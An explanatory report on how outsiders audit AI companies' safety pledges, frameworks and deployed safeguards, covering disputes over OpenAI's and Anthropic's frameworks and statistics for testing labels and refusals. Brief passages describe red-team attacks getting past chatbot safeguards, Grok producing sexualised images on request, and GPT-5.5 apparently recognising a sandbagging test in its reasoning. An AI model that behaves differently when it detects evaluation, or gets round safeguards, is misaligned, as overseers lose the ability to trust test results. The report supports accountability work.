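The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, and Apple came last with four. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

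Small differences between companies mean little because the scorers often disagreed. Two researchers first scored every item separately and gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases (76%). If each had awarded points at random 53% of the time, they would still have agreed in about 50% of cases (0.53² + 0.47²), so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team discussed the disputed items before settling the final scores, but different judgments could easily have reversed a one-point lead.

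The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because they cover only one date. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Why public documents measure disclosure

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside tests. This was fair in one sense, because every company controlled the evidence about itself. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, a company could keep its promises without publishing proof that it had.

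The problem is most serious for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies scored 17% on average for this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A similar average could come from a fairly secure industry or an insecure one. If 80% of companies protected their weights well but only a quarter of those published evidence of it, the score would be 20%. It would also be 20% if only a fifth of companies protected their weights and all of those published evidence.

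Some secrecy about weight security is justified, since a detailed description of the protections could help an attacker. But at least one company earned each of the three points available in this area, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

Published evidence can also make a company's conduct look better than it is. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

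The highest-scoring commitment was on watermarks and provenance, at 92%. Many companies earned those points automatically because they made no image, video or audio models. The eight that did averaged 84%, and Meta got full marks. Yet in March 2026, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its generator. The two assessments were 15 months apart and used different criteria, so they don't strictly conflict, but only Indicator checked files.

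### The Munich accord on elections

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X signed an accord against AI-made content that deceives voters. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reviews what the 27 signatories reported about the accord's eight commitments. The review covers three opportunities the companies had to describe their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December.

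In response to Warner's letter, 85% of the companies provided information. Fewer than half provided an update for the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities, the companies reported on an average of 66% of the commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times.

The reviewers placed each commitment in one of three categories: met, partly met, and not reported or showing no progress. They excused companies from commitments that did not fit their business. For example, they did not expect the chip designer ARM to have a policy on deceptive posts. Each company kept its best rating from the three opportunities. According to the methods appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers accepted the companies' claims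 as truthful and did not check them against outside information. The ratings therefore favor companies that wrote a good answer over any that acted but did not reply.

Some answers were too vague to check. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but did not describe what those teams did. Google reported contributing €25 million to the Global Fact Check Fund. The fund could confirm or deny the payment, but confirmation would not show how many voters the money had helped.

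The signatories had promised to be transparent with the public about their efforts, so a company that published nothing broke that commitment. Its silence does not show whether it did the work promised in the other seven commitments. Just Security similarly criticises the accord for lacking concrete benchmarks. The Brennan Center recommends that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, which would reduce the reliance on their own reports.

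### What safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is a company's plan for handling severe risks from its models. The company names dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, sets a threshold for each, and promises certain safeguards if a model crosses it. According to Fortune (2026), the central promise of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that the company will not release a model it rates "high" in any risk area without first putting safeguards in place.

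A breach of this commitment is much easier to identify than a breach of a promise to take reasonable precautions, since releasing a high-risk model with no safeguards would plainly violate it. But the developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise the commitment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two risks: AI that automates AI research, and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. A revision can be an improvement, but an auditor has to check a model against the version in force at the model's release.

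To apply a framework, a developer needs tests of the model before and after it adds safeguards. Testers first try to find out what the model can do without safeguards, which determines whether it has crossed a threshold. They then try to get past the finished product's refusals, filters and monitoring to see how much of that ability a user can still use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks without safeguards and 6 with them. The safeguards prevent 90% of the successes (1 − 6/60). A weaker model completes 5 tasks without safeguards and 3 with them, a reduction of 40%. The first developer's safeguards produce the larger reduction, but the final figures alone, 6 and 3, could suggest that the second developer's are better. The figure without safeguards also matters if somebody steals the first model's weights, because the thief would have the model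 that completes 60 tasks.

Weak testing makes AI models look safer than they are. If testers lack the skill or time to bring out a model's abilities, the developer may wrongly decide that it needs no extra safeguards. Poor safeguards will also seem to work if testers make little effort to get past them in the finished product.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. But OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was treating the model as high although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. The company listed safeguards including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

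The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that these were not enough. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards in place before the release, and accused it of breaking California's AI safety law.

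OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model.

The two sides disagreed about what the framework required:

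| What the model has | Extra safeguards under Midas's reading | Extra safeguards under OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | Required | Required |
| High cyber risk only | Required | Not required |

Under OpenAI's reading, releasing the model without the extra safeguards complied with the framework only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI advertised the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That is a clear reason to check for long-range autonomy but not proof of it, because a model can work on a long task under supervision without being autonomous in the framework's sense. An auditor would need a definition of long-range autonomy and a test result to compare with it.

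OpenAI may well have always intended this reading, and there is a reasonable case for it, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But the company published the clarification together with the model it affected. Publishing it earlier would have let outsiders object before the release. A framework can't restrain a developer much if the developer decides what an ambiguous rule means when it wants to release a model.

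### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Anthropic's dispute was about a measurement of how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic tracks this because AI that helps to build more capable AI could outpace the people trying to make it safe. SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In the August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident of this than before.

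METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

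METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public report also understated the acceleration in one respect, by describing it as "less than two". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

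The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had acknowledged some doubt. But Anthropic did not say how close the estimate was to the threshold, which was the most important information for a reader judging whether the threshold had been reached. Anthropic also gave METR the private report that revealed the difference, which a company trying to hide it would have been unlikely to do.

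On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace had doubled, that share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. AI's full contribution would be larger if it had already been speeding up research during the earlier period.

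Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of exactly two therefore depends on the choice of baseline and on whether other causes count. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR had less access for its October review of another part of the risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026),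 which was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review or redacted passages, but did neither.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions in the November study. In its reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. It said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, so it would not show them even to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but did not discuss the wording of the August report.

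The concern about helping rivals is plausible, since the evidence describes how a leading developer speeds up its research. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how many of them safety alone would have justified.

### Harms that are rare or have not happened

A developer could follow its framework perfectly and still be unable to show that it had prevented a catastrophe. If safeguards halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of four years without one would rise from 92% (0.98⁴) to only 96% (0.99⁴). Because these chances are so close, four years without a catastrophe would provide hardly any evidence that the safeguards worked.

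A quiet record doesn't even show that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, the highest yearly chance that would still leave a 5% chance of n quiet years is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After four quiet years, p is 53%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 quiet years, and developers replace their models far too often for those years to count as repeated tests of the same model.

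The Munich accord's effect is also hard to isolate. The Brennan Center acknowledges there is no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the outcome of a major election. That may be partly because of what the signatories did, or such disinformation may rarely decide elections anyway.

Developers can learn more from test attacks on the safeguards, because testers can make hundreds of attempts. The same formula applies, with attempts in place of years. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. But even at a success rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a cleverer attacker may use a method that the testers never tried.

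Companies can also measure whether their safeguards are running. A company could report what share of requests passed through its filters each month, how quickly its staff responded to a planted alarm, and how many days passed between a model crossing a threshold and the promised safeguards taking effect. These figures measure compliance, but they can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it.

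According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. It then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed no higher than "low". If the gap let some requests bypass the classifiers, laboratory tests would not have revealed it, but a monthly count of the requests the classifiers checked might have.

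## Testing a deployed safeguard from outside

People outside a company can't count the requests that pass through its filters, but they can send test requests to the finished product and record what happens. Social scientists used this method on people long before anyone used it on software. To study housing discrimination, for example, they sent two testers, one black and one white, to ask the same landlord for a room. They could compare the landlord's answers without knowing what the landlord was thinking. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Christian Sandvig, an early proponent of auditing algorithms this way, pointed out that researchers can conduct such audits "without transparency".

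An outside test can show that something happens, but often not why. Stanford HAI gives the example of Latanya Sweeney's study, which linked searches for Black-sounding names to adverts mentioning arrest records. Google might have targeted those names deliberately, or the pattern might have come from what users searched for and clicked on. Similarly, a missing AI label could be the fault of the generator, the phone or the platform.

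Auditors of AI safeguards have no single standard to follow. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps for studying platforms under EU law. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU. It gives good advice on planning and recording tests but does not cover safeguard testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers safeguards, though OpenAI is one of the companies that auditors examine. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, fewer than 5% of the audits referred to an established standard or certification.

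### Turning a promise into a claim that could prove false

The auditor first has to rewrite the announcement as a claim that a test could disprove. Meta, for instance, promised to label AI-generated images without specifying how soon a label would appear or where. A testable version would be: "When someone posts an unedited image from Google's or OpenAI's generator on Instagram, viewers can see an AI label on the post within 24 hours." The auditor should publish the company's original words next to this version, because the auditor added the time limit and the position of the label.

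The claim should also specify whether users are trying to get around the safeguard. OpenAI warns that a test with simple prompts supports only a claim about resistance to simple prompts. Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 with a tool they built to reuse a successful attack from one message to the next. It worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had given them. An audit of ordinary use doesn't need such a tool, but it can't show that a product resists determined attackers.

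The next step is to list the products, languages, devices and account types that the promise covers. Restrictions on Grok's public account, for example, left the app largely unaffected. Suppose an auditor tests three generators with images and videos, on phones and desktop computers, and from new and established accounts. That makes 24 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), and 16 uploads for each would total 384. The auditor should assign files to devices and accounts at random, so that the most difficult files don't all go through a phone.

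The overall labeling rate in an audit depends on the mix of test files. If a platform labels every file from one generator and none from another, an audit with equal numbers of each will produce a rate of 50%. But if 90% of the AI images people post come from the first generator and the rest from the second, the platform labels 90% of the AI images posted. Publishing a separate rate for each generator lets readers recalculate the overall rate for a more realistic mix.

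### Choosing a method

Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) lists seven methods that don't require the company's cooperation, including collecting public web pages automatically and recruiting volunteers. These four approaches cover most tests of AI safeguards:

| Method | What the auditor does | Well suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded test | Posts files of known origin, or sends requests that the product should refuse | Labels, detectors and refusals | The material may differ from what people really post or request |
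| Simulated user | Runs an account that behaves like a certain kind of person | Children's modes, recommendations and long conversations | The imitation may be unrealistic |
| Test complaint | Reports a problem and records what happens | Reporting systems and helplines | It takes up staff time that real complaints need |
| Sample of live content | Draws existing posts at random and examines them | Labels on material already in circulation | The auditor has to infer where the material came from |

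Simulated users are most informative in pairs that differ in one respect. Panigutti and colleagues describe a study of TikTok in which researchers created pairs of accounts that differed only in, for example, language, location or which creators they followed. Following a creator influenced TikTok's recommendations most. To test a children's mode, an auditor could hold the same long conversation on two accounts, one with the mode on and one with it off.

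Test complaints can reveal failures that product tests miss. The New York State Comptroller's staff found that most of their test calls about hiring software never reached the department responsible. Reading employers' websites would not have revealed this.

### Scoring rules and controls

The auditor should decide how to score each outcome before seeing any results, because borderline cases can change the conclusion. In Reuters' tests of Grok, 24 of the 98 requests produced no sexualised image, but only seven of those 24 drew a clear refusal. The safeguard's success rate is therefore 24% if all 24 count as successes, but 7% if only the clear refusals do. Either rule is defensible, but an auditor who chooses after the test can pick the one that gives the more striking result.

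The International Network recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the plan before collecting data. Publishing the full plan would warn the company, so the auditor can publish a hash of the plan instead. Once the auditor releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed. A small trial run, which doesn't count towards the result, will usually reveal cases that the scoring rule doesn't cover.

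Some results will remain unclear even with a good rule. *Watermarking* proposes that detectors report "inconclusive" when the evidence supports neither answer, and auditors can do the same. They should publish the number of inconclusive cases and show how the rate changes if they all count as successes or all as failures.

An AI model can score thousands of results cheaply, but people need to check a random sample of its decisions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in a customer-facing AI system. A product may still have many failures even if such a judge reports almost none.

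The test also needs controls, which are cases where the auditor already knows what should happen. A positive control for Instagram could be an original file whose Content Credentials a public validator can read. If Instagram has labelled such files before but now labels none, the auditor should check for a mistake in the test before blaming the platform. A negative control could be an unedited photograph from an ordinary camera, which shouldn't get an AI label. For a chatbot's restrictions, the negative controls are harmless requests that the chatbot should fulfil. Without them, a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

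A test needs many negative controls. If none of 100 real photographs gets a label, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, a platform where people post hundreds of millions of real photographs would wrongly label millions of them.

For every test, the auditor should save the original file or request, a screenshot of the result, the date, the country, the device, and the versions of the app and generator. Companies change their products often, and without these records nobody can tell whether a different result next month comes from a change to the platform or to the test.

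### Seeded tests and samples of live content

In a seeded test, the auditor makes and posts the files, so they know which ones should get a label. But auditors usually post harmless pictures straight from well-known generators, while a person spreading a fake may use an obscure tool or post a screenshot. A sample of live content includes such fakes, but the auditor has to work out which posts are AI-generated.

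Uploading test content and sampling live posts can produce very different results. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms labelled 61% of the content the researchers uploaded but only 33% of the deepfakes already in circulation. The 33% figure is based on 43 posts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 47%. Samples of live posts also miss those a platform has already deleted, which may include the worst ones.

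Many auditors use a detector to find AI-made posts in a live sample, and the detector's errors distort the result. In an invented example, the detector catches 80% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 5% of human-made ones. The platform labels 40% of AI-made posts and never labels human-made ones by mistake.

| | AI-made posts | Human-made posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
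| Flagged by the detector | 800 | 450 | 1,250 |
| Flagged and labelled by the platform | 320 | 0 | 320 |

An auditor who trusted the detector would report that AI made 12.5% of the posts, when the true figure is 10%. The error in the labelling rate would be larger. The platform would appear to label 25.6% of AI-made posts (320 out of 1,250) instead of 40%, because the auditor would count 450 posts made by people as unlabelled AI posts.

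If the auditor knows the detector's error rates, a formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share of AI-made posts:

true share = (m − f) / (t − f)

Here m is the share of posts that the detector flags, t is its detection rate and f is its false-positive rate. The formula works because the flagged posts include both correct and false flags. In the example, (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives 10%. The auditor can then estimate that 450 of the flags are false, subtract them from the total, and get the true labelling rate of 40% (320 out of 800).

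The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the false-positive rate were 7%, the true share would be 7.5%, but an auditor who assumed 5% would still report 10%. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) measured false positives on scientific papers from 2020 to 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT existed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a classifier on cases with known answers, and it correctly labeled 61 of 70 positives and 91 of 94 negatives. The range around the study's final result includes the uncertainty in those two rates.

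Estimating the labelling rate also requires assuming that the detector finds labelled and unlabelled AI posts equally well. If the detector and the platform rely on the same watermark, the detector will mostly find posts that the platform has also recognised, so the estimate will be too high.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used careful sampling to study 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to August 2026. They divided websites into six groups by how prominently other sites link to them, then drew sites at random within each group and pages at random within each site. Because they knew each page's chance of selection, they could give more weight to pages from rarely sampled groups.

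Researchers estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. They used pages from before 2022 as negative controls. The detectors' error rates varied by language, and one detector found only 15% of AI text in a test on languages other than English, so the researchers used it only on English pages. The study measures how common AI text is, not whether a safeguard works, but an audit of labels on live posts could use the same design. Auditors would have difficulty getting a list of posts to sample from, since most of them have to search by keyword.

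### Confidence intervals for published counts

Even a well-designed test gives a slightly different answer each time. A 95% confidence interval shows how much of that variation chance could explain. The usual formula for a rate p from n tests is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In October 2025, platforms labelled 169 of the 516 posts in Indicator's audit, or 32.8%. The 95% confidence interval is about 4 points either way, from 28.7% to 36.8%. If Indicator repeated the audit many times with similar files and the platforms didn't change, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate for files of that kind. The interval doesn't apply to all AI content on the platforms, because Indicator didn't sample its posts from all such content.

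The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data. With 100 tests per sample, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval is:

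(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Published result | Count | Rate | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled on five platforms, October 2025 | 169 of 516 | 33% | 29% to 37% | 29% to 37% |
| Images labelled by Instagram, March 2026 | 15 of 105 | 14% | 8% to 21% | 9% to 22% |
| Files labelled by Instagram, September 2026 | 14 of 17 | 82% | 64% to 100.5% | 59% to 94% |
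| Those with Content Credentials | 11 of 11 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Sexualised images from Grok, first round | 45 of 55 | 82% | 72% to 92% | 70% to 90% |
| Sexualised images from Grok, second round | 29 of 43 | 67% | 53% to 81% | 53% to 80% |

For the smallest samples, the usual confidence interval formula gives an upper limit slightly above 100% for the share of files Instagram labels. When 11 out of 11 tests succeed, the formula implies that Instagram certainly never misses a file with Content Credentials. The Wilson interval for the same result shows that Instagram might still miss about a quarter of them.

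To compare two rounds, an auditor needs an interval for the difference:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Grok's rate of producing sexualised images fell by 14 points between Reuters' two rounds of testing. The fall may reflect a real change in Grok, but the test can't establish that, because its results are compatible with anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3. If Grok hadn't changed, a difference of at least 14 points in either direction would still appear about one time in ten.

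### Why a few people's prompts are not a random sample

These formulas assume that each result is independent of the others. Nine reporters wrote all of Reuters' requests, and one reporter's wording might work better than another's throughout. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and they reduce the amount of information in a sample. With m requests from each writer, the variance of the measured rate grows by this factor:

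1 + (m − 1)ρ

The correlation ρ is 0 if the writer makes no difference and 1 if all of a writer's requests have the same result. If the reporters wrote equal numbers of requests and ρ were 0.1, the interval around Grok's 14-point fall would widen from ±17 to ±21 points. Uploading one picture to several platforms also creates clusters, since a file without metadata may go unlabelled on all of them.

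A more serious problem is that the reporters' requests differed from those of real users, and no formula can correct for this. The reporters often told Grok that the person in the picture had not consented, which someone with bad intentions might not mention. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how often abusive requests succeeded on Grok. It is still strong evidence against any claim that Grok blocked such requests, because a few clear failures can disprove it however the auditor chose the prompts.

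To estimate the rate for real users, an auditor needs their requests. Many people had posted requests to Grok publicly on X, so an auditor could have resent a random sample of them with photographs of consenting adults. Where requests are private, an auditor can ask a large and varied group of volunteers to write some, though the volunteers may not be typical users.

### How many tests a 10-point change requires

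Before repeating an audit, the auditor should calculate how many tests would reveal a change worth knowing about. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of tests needed in each round is then:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

An auditor needs 366 posts in each round to detect a rise in labelling from 33% to 43%. They would need 93 to detect a 20-point rise and 1,434 to detect a 5-point rise, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number of posts required. Reuters used rounds of 55 and 43 requests, which were enough to reliably detect only a change of about 25 points or more.

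These numbers apply to a single rate. An auditor who wants to detect a 10-point change on each of five platforms needs about 366 posts per platform, or more than 1,800 in each round. Each of the 24 combinations in the earlier example would have only 16 uploads, and if half of those uploads get a label, the interval is roughly 25 points either way. Sixteen uploads are enough to notice a combination where nearly everything fails, but not to rank the combinations.

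Using the same files in both rounds can greatly reduce the number needed, because the difficulty of each file no longer adds to the chance variation. Suppose 15% of the files gain a label between rounds and 5% lose one, a net rise of 10 points. About 150 files would then be enough, instead of 366. The disadvantage is that the company may have seen the files by the second round.

### When the company knows the test

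A company that has seen the test files can raise its score without improving the safeguard. The simplest way is to recognise those files or the auditor's accounts and treat them differently. Engineers might also fix a problem only for the generators in the audit.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits of small AI models with different amounts of access. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings when estimating how differently a model treated two groups. But access to the internal workings was decisive when a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one query as its answer to another. This suggests that an outside audit is better at measuring a rate than at catching a company that cheats, although the experiment used models far simpler than a commercial chatbot.

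Chatbots can also recognise a test without any help from the company. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score could block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised the test. Auditors can reduce this risk by writing requests that look like those of ordinary users.

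An auditor can best guard against a platform tuning its system to the test by keeping some of the test files secret. The auditor could make 400 files before the first round, use a random 200 in that round, and add the other 200 in the second. If the platform then labels 80% of the repeated files but only 50% of the new ones, the gap of 30 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, would be strong evidence that the repeated files no longer represent the platform's normal performance. If it labels both sets equally well, any improvement since the first round probably extends to other files of the same kind.

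Secrecy makes an audit harder for others to check. According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart advises evaluators to explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive test material. An auditor can also publish the files used in the first round once that round ends, and keep only the unused ones private.

The company should be able to reply before publication, since it may know that a feature was temporarily switched off or that the auditor misread the promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Ideally, the auditor should contact the company after collecting all the data. Reuters asked xAI for comment before its second round of testing, so even a clear improvement might have been only a reaction to the journalists' questions.

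A fixed schedule, such as every three months, prevents the auditor from testing only after a scandal. If the auditor has to change the method, running the old and new versions side by side once will show how much of any difference in results comes from the method. METR did something similar when it re-evaluated models after expanding its set of tasks and moving to new testing software.

### Protecting people during a test

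A seeded test can affect real users. Panigutti and colleagues use the term "carrier puppets" for test accounts that publish actual content, such as adverts, and so may change what other people see. To limit this risk, an auditor can test labels with a picture of an invented street, which works as well as a fake explosion. The auditor can reduce the risk further by posting from accounts without followers and deleting the posts after recording the result.

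Tests of sexual deepfakes need photographs of consenting adults, like those the Reuters reporters used. Auditors must not try to generate sexual images of children, because making them is a crime in many countries, even to test a filter. The public has to rely on bodies with legal authority to test that part of a safeguard, or on samples of what the product has already made.

Auditors should file only as many test complaints as they need and tell the operator afterwards which ones were tests. Fake accounts and automated collection of posts often break a platform's terms of service, so auditors need legal advice before they start.

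Some of these precautions make a test less realistic. A platform may treat an empty account with no followers differently from one with thousands, and a harmless street scene may not trigger checks that a fake explosion would. An auditor can estimate the effect of using an empty account by asking a few people with established accounts to post some of the same harmless files.

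## Estimating whether a safeguard changed anything

A platform can comply with a law without reducing the harm the law targets. Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, whether real or deepfake, within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. But posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, disappear within days anyway, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), judge that removal requests there are probably too slow to help. For example, if a post would expire after 72 hours and the victim reports it after 24, 4chan can comply by deleting it 48 hours later, when it would have expired anyway.

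Victims also can't report images that are hidden from them. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* notes that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages. A platform could answer every removal request on time while those images continued to spread.

### Why before and after can mislead

Comparing the amount of harm before and after a safeguard starts doesn't isolate the safeguard's effect, because the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed. Companies often act after a scandal, when the harm is at its peak and likely to fall whatever they do. Some of the drop in Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, for example, may have come from users tiring of the craze. The comparison can also hide a safeguard's effect when a harm is growing quickly, because a safeguard that prevents a fifth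 of the harm can still leave a higher count than before.

Harm can also move to places where nobody is measuring it, which researchers call displacement. In February 2018 Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers that swapped celebrities' faces into pornography. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many members moved to MrDeepfakes, a website that became one of the largest for sexual deepfakes. Counting only on Reddit would have made the ban look completely successful. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe a similar case, also from 2018, in which two large sex-advertising sites closed two weeks after Congress passed a pair of laws against sex trafficking, but within months offshore sites had significantly more adverts and visitors.

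To separate a safeguard's effect from everything else, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual. If Y₁ is the amount of harm with the safeguard and Y₀ is the amount there would have been without it over the same period, then:

effect = Y₁ − Y₀

A negative effect means the safeguard reduced the harm. Researchers can count the harm that occurred with the safeguard (Y₁), but they have to infer the harm that would have occurred without it (Y₀) from people, places or websites the safeguard didn't reach.

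### Random assignment by the operator

An operator can get the most reliable estimate by choosing at random who gets the safeguard. A platform could show a new label to a random half of its users for a month and count how often each half shares AI-made posts. With millions of users, the two halves will be almost identical in age, politics and other traits, so the half without the label provides a good estimate of Y₀. The experiments on labels also assigned people at random, but they used survey volunteers, while a platform can count real shares.

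The platform must record who was in each half and what they shared. It should count everyone, including people who never scrolled to a labelled post, because those who reached one may be heavier users.

The method assumes that the label affects only the half that can see it. If someone in that half decides not to share a fake, their friends in the other half may never come across it. Both halves then share less, and the comparison understates the effect. The platform can limit this problem by assigning whole countries instead of individuals. But a test in 40 countries has only 40 units to compare, however many people live in them, so chance affects the result much more.

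### Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences

Companies often launch a feature in some countries before others. The countries that are still waiting can then serve as the comparison, even if nobody chose them at random. The method is called difference-in-differences. If A is the group with the safeguard and B the group still waiting, the estimate is:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

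The table uses invented numbers of fakes posted per week.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the safeguard | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| Countries still waiting | 800 | 1,000 | +200 |

The safeguard prevented an estimated 100 fakes a week. The weekly number of fakes rose by 100 in the countries with the safeguard (the first row), but by 200 in the countries where nothing had changed, so the estimated effect is 100 − 200 = −100. Someone who looked only at the first row could wrongly conclude that the safeguard failed.

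This calculation assumes that without the safeguard both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more believable if the two groups rose and fell together for many weeks before the launch. The result also depends on whether "the same amount" means a number or a percentage. The waiting countries had a 25% rise, and the same percentage rise would have taken the first group to 1,250, which makes the effect −150.

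Researchers need the exact launch dates and counts of harm, measured the same way, for groups with and without the safeguard. Several launch dates are better than one, because an election or a new image generator is unlikely to coincide with all of them. A company can bias the comparison by launching first in countries where the problem has just risen sharply, since the harm there would probably have fallen anyway.

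### Synthetic control

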